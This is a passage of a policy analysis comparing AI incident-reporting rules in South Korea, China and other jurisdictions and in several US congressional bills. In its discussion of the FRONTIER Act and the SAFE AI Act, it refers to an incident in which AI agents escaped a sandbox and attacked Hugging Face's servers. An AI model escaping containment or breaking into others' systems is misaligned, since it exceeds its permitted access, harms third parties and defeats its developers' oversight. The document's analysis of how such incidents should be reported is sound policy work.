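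South Korea's reporting requirements are easy to overstate. Wei and Heim, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, list the country among four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in its main AI law or enforcement decree. A further rule for the most capable models was out for consultation in summer 2026 and may fill part of the gap.

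Several countries take reports of AI incidents through channels built for other problems, such as cyberattacks, money laundering or privacy breaches. This is quick, since the regulator already knows the companies. But an AI failure that involves no stolen data, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has partly avoided this by telling companies to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or other uses of generative AI.

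None of the 20 jurisdictions has a body that combines reports across developers. If several models failed in the same way, each developer would report only its own cases, and no authority would be responsible for spotting the pattern.

China uses a different trigger for reporting. According to Wei and Heim, the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The duty to report to the government therefore depends on what a model produces, so it might not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers without producing illegal content.

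### The bills before the US Congress

Three major frontier AI proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three on incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident, but the theft of weights and loss of control would count even if no one was injured. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The developer in the earlier example, which discovers a theft in March and learns of an injury in June, would have to report in March.

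The bill would probably have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face attack, because agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company's servers are arguably out of control. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute that such an attack qualifies. It also doesn't cover near misses as such.

Reports would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more detail by regulation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The fines would apply to every frontier developer, including small ones. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records, including those on internal use, so someone other than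 the company might notice an unreported incident.

The reporting section contains no safe harbour. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations and objected to its effect on state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the bill would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws.

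The other two proposals rely more on direct oversight, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This approval process would come too late to respond to an incident during testing, though officials could ask about earlier incidents before deciding.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of an escape or a server takeover without waiting for the company to decide it was reportable. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give a victim like Hugging Face a claim for its losses, but it would make a developer more reluctant to volunteer that its model was responsible. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

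Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is a narrower bill that deals only with reporting. Developers would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it, and the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Moran's office says companies could send an initial report and supplement it later. Commerce would decide which models the bill covers and which events are serious enough to report, after consulting developers and other experts. It could adjust the thresholds as models change, but companies wouldn't know what they had to report until the department had set them.
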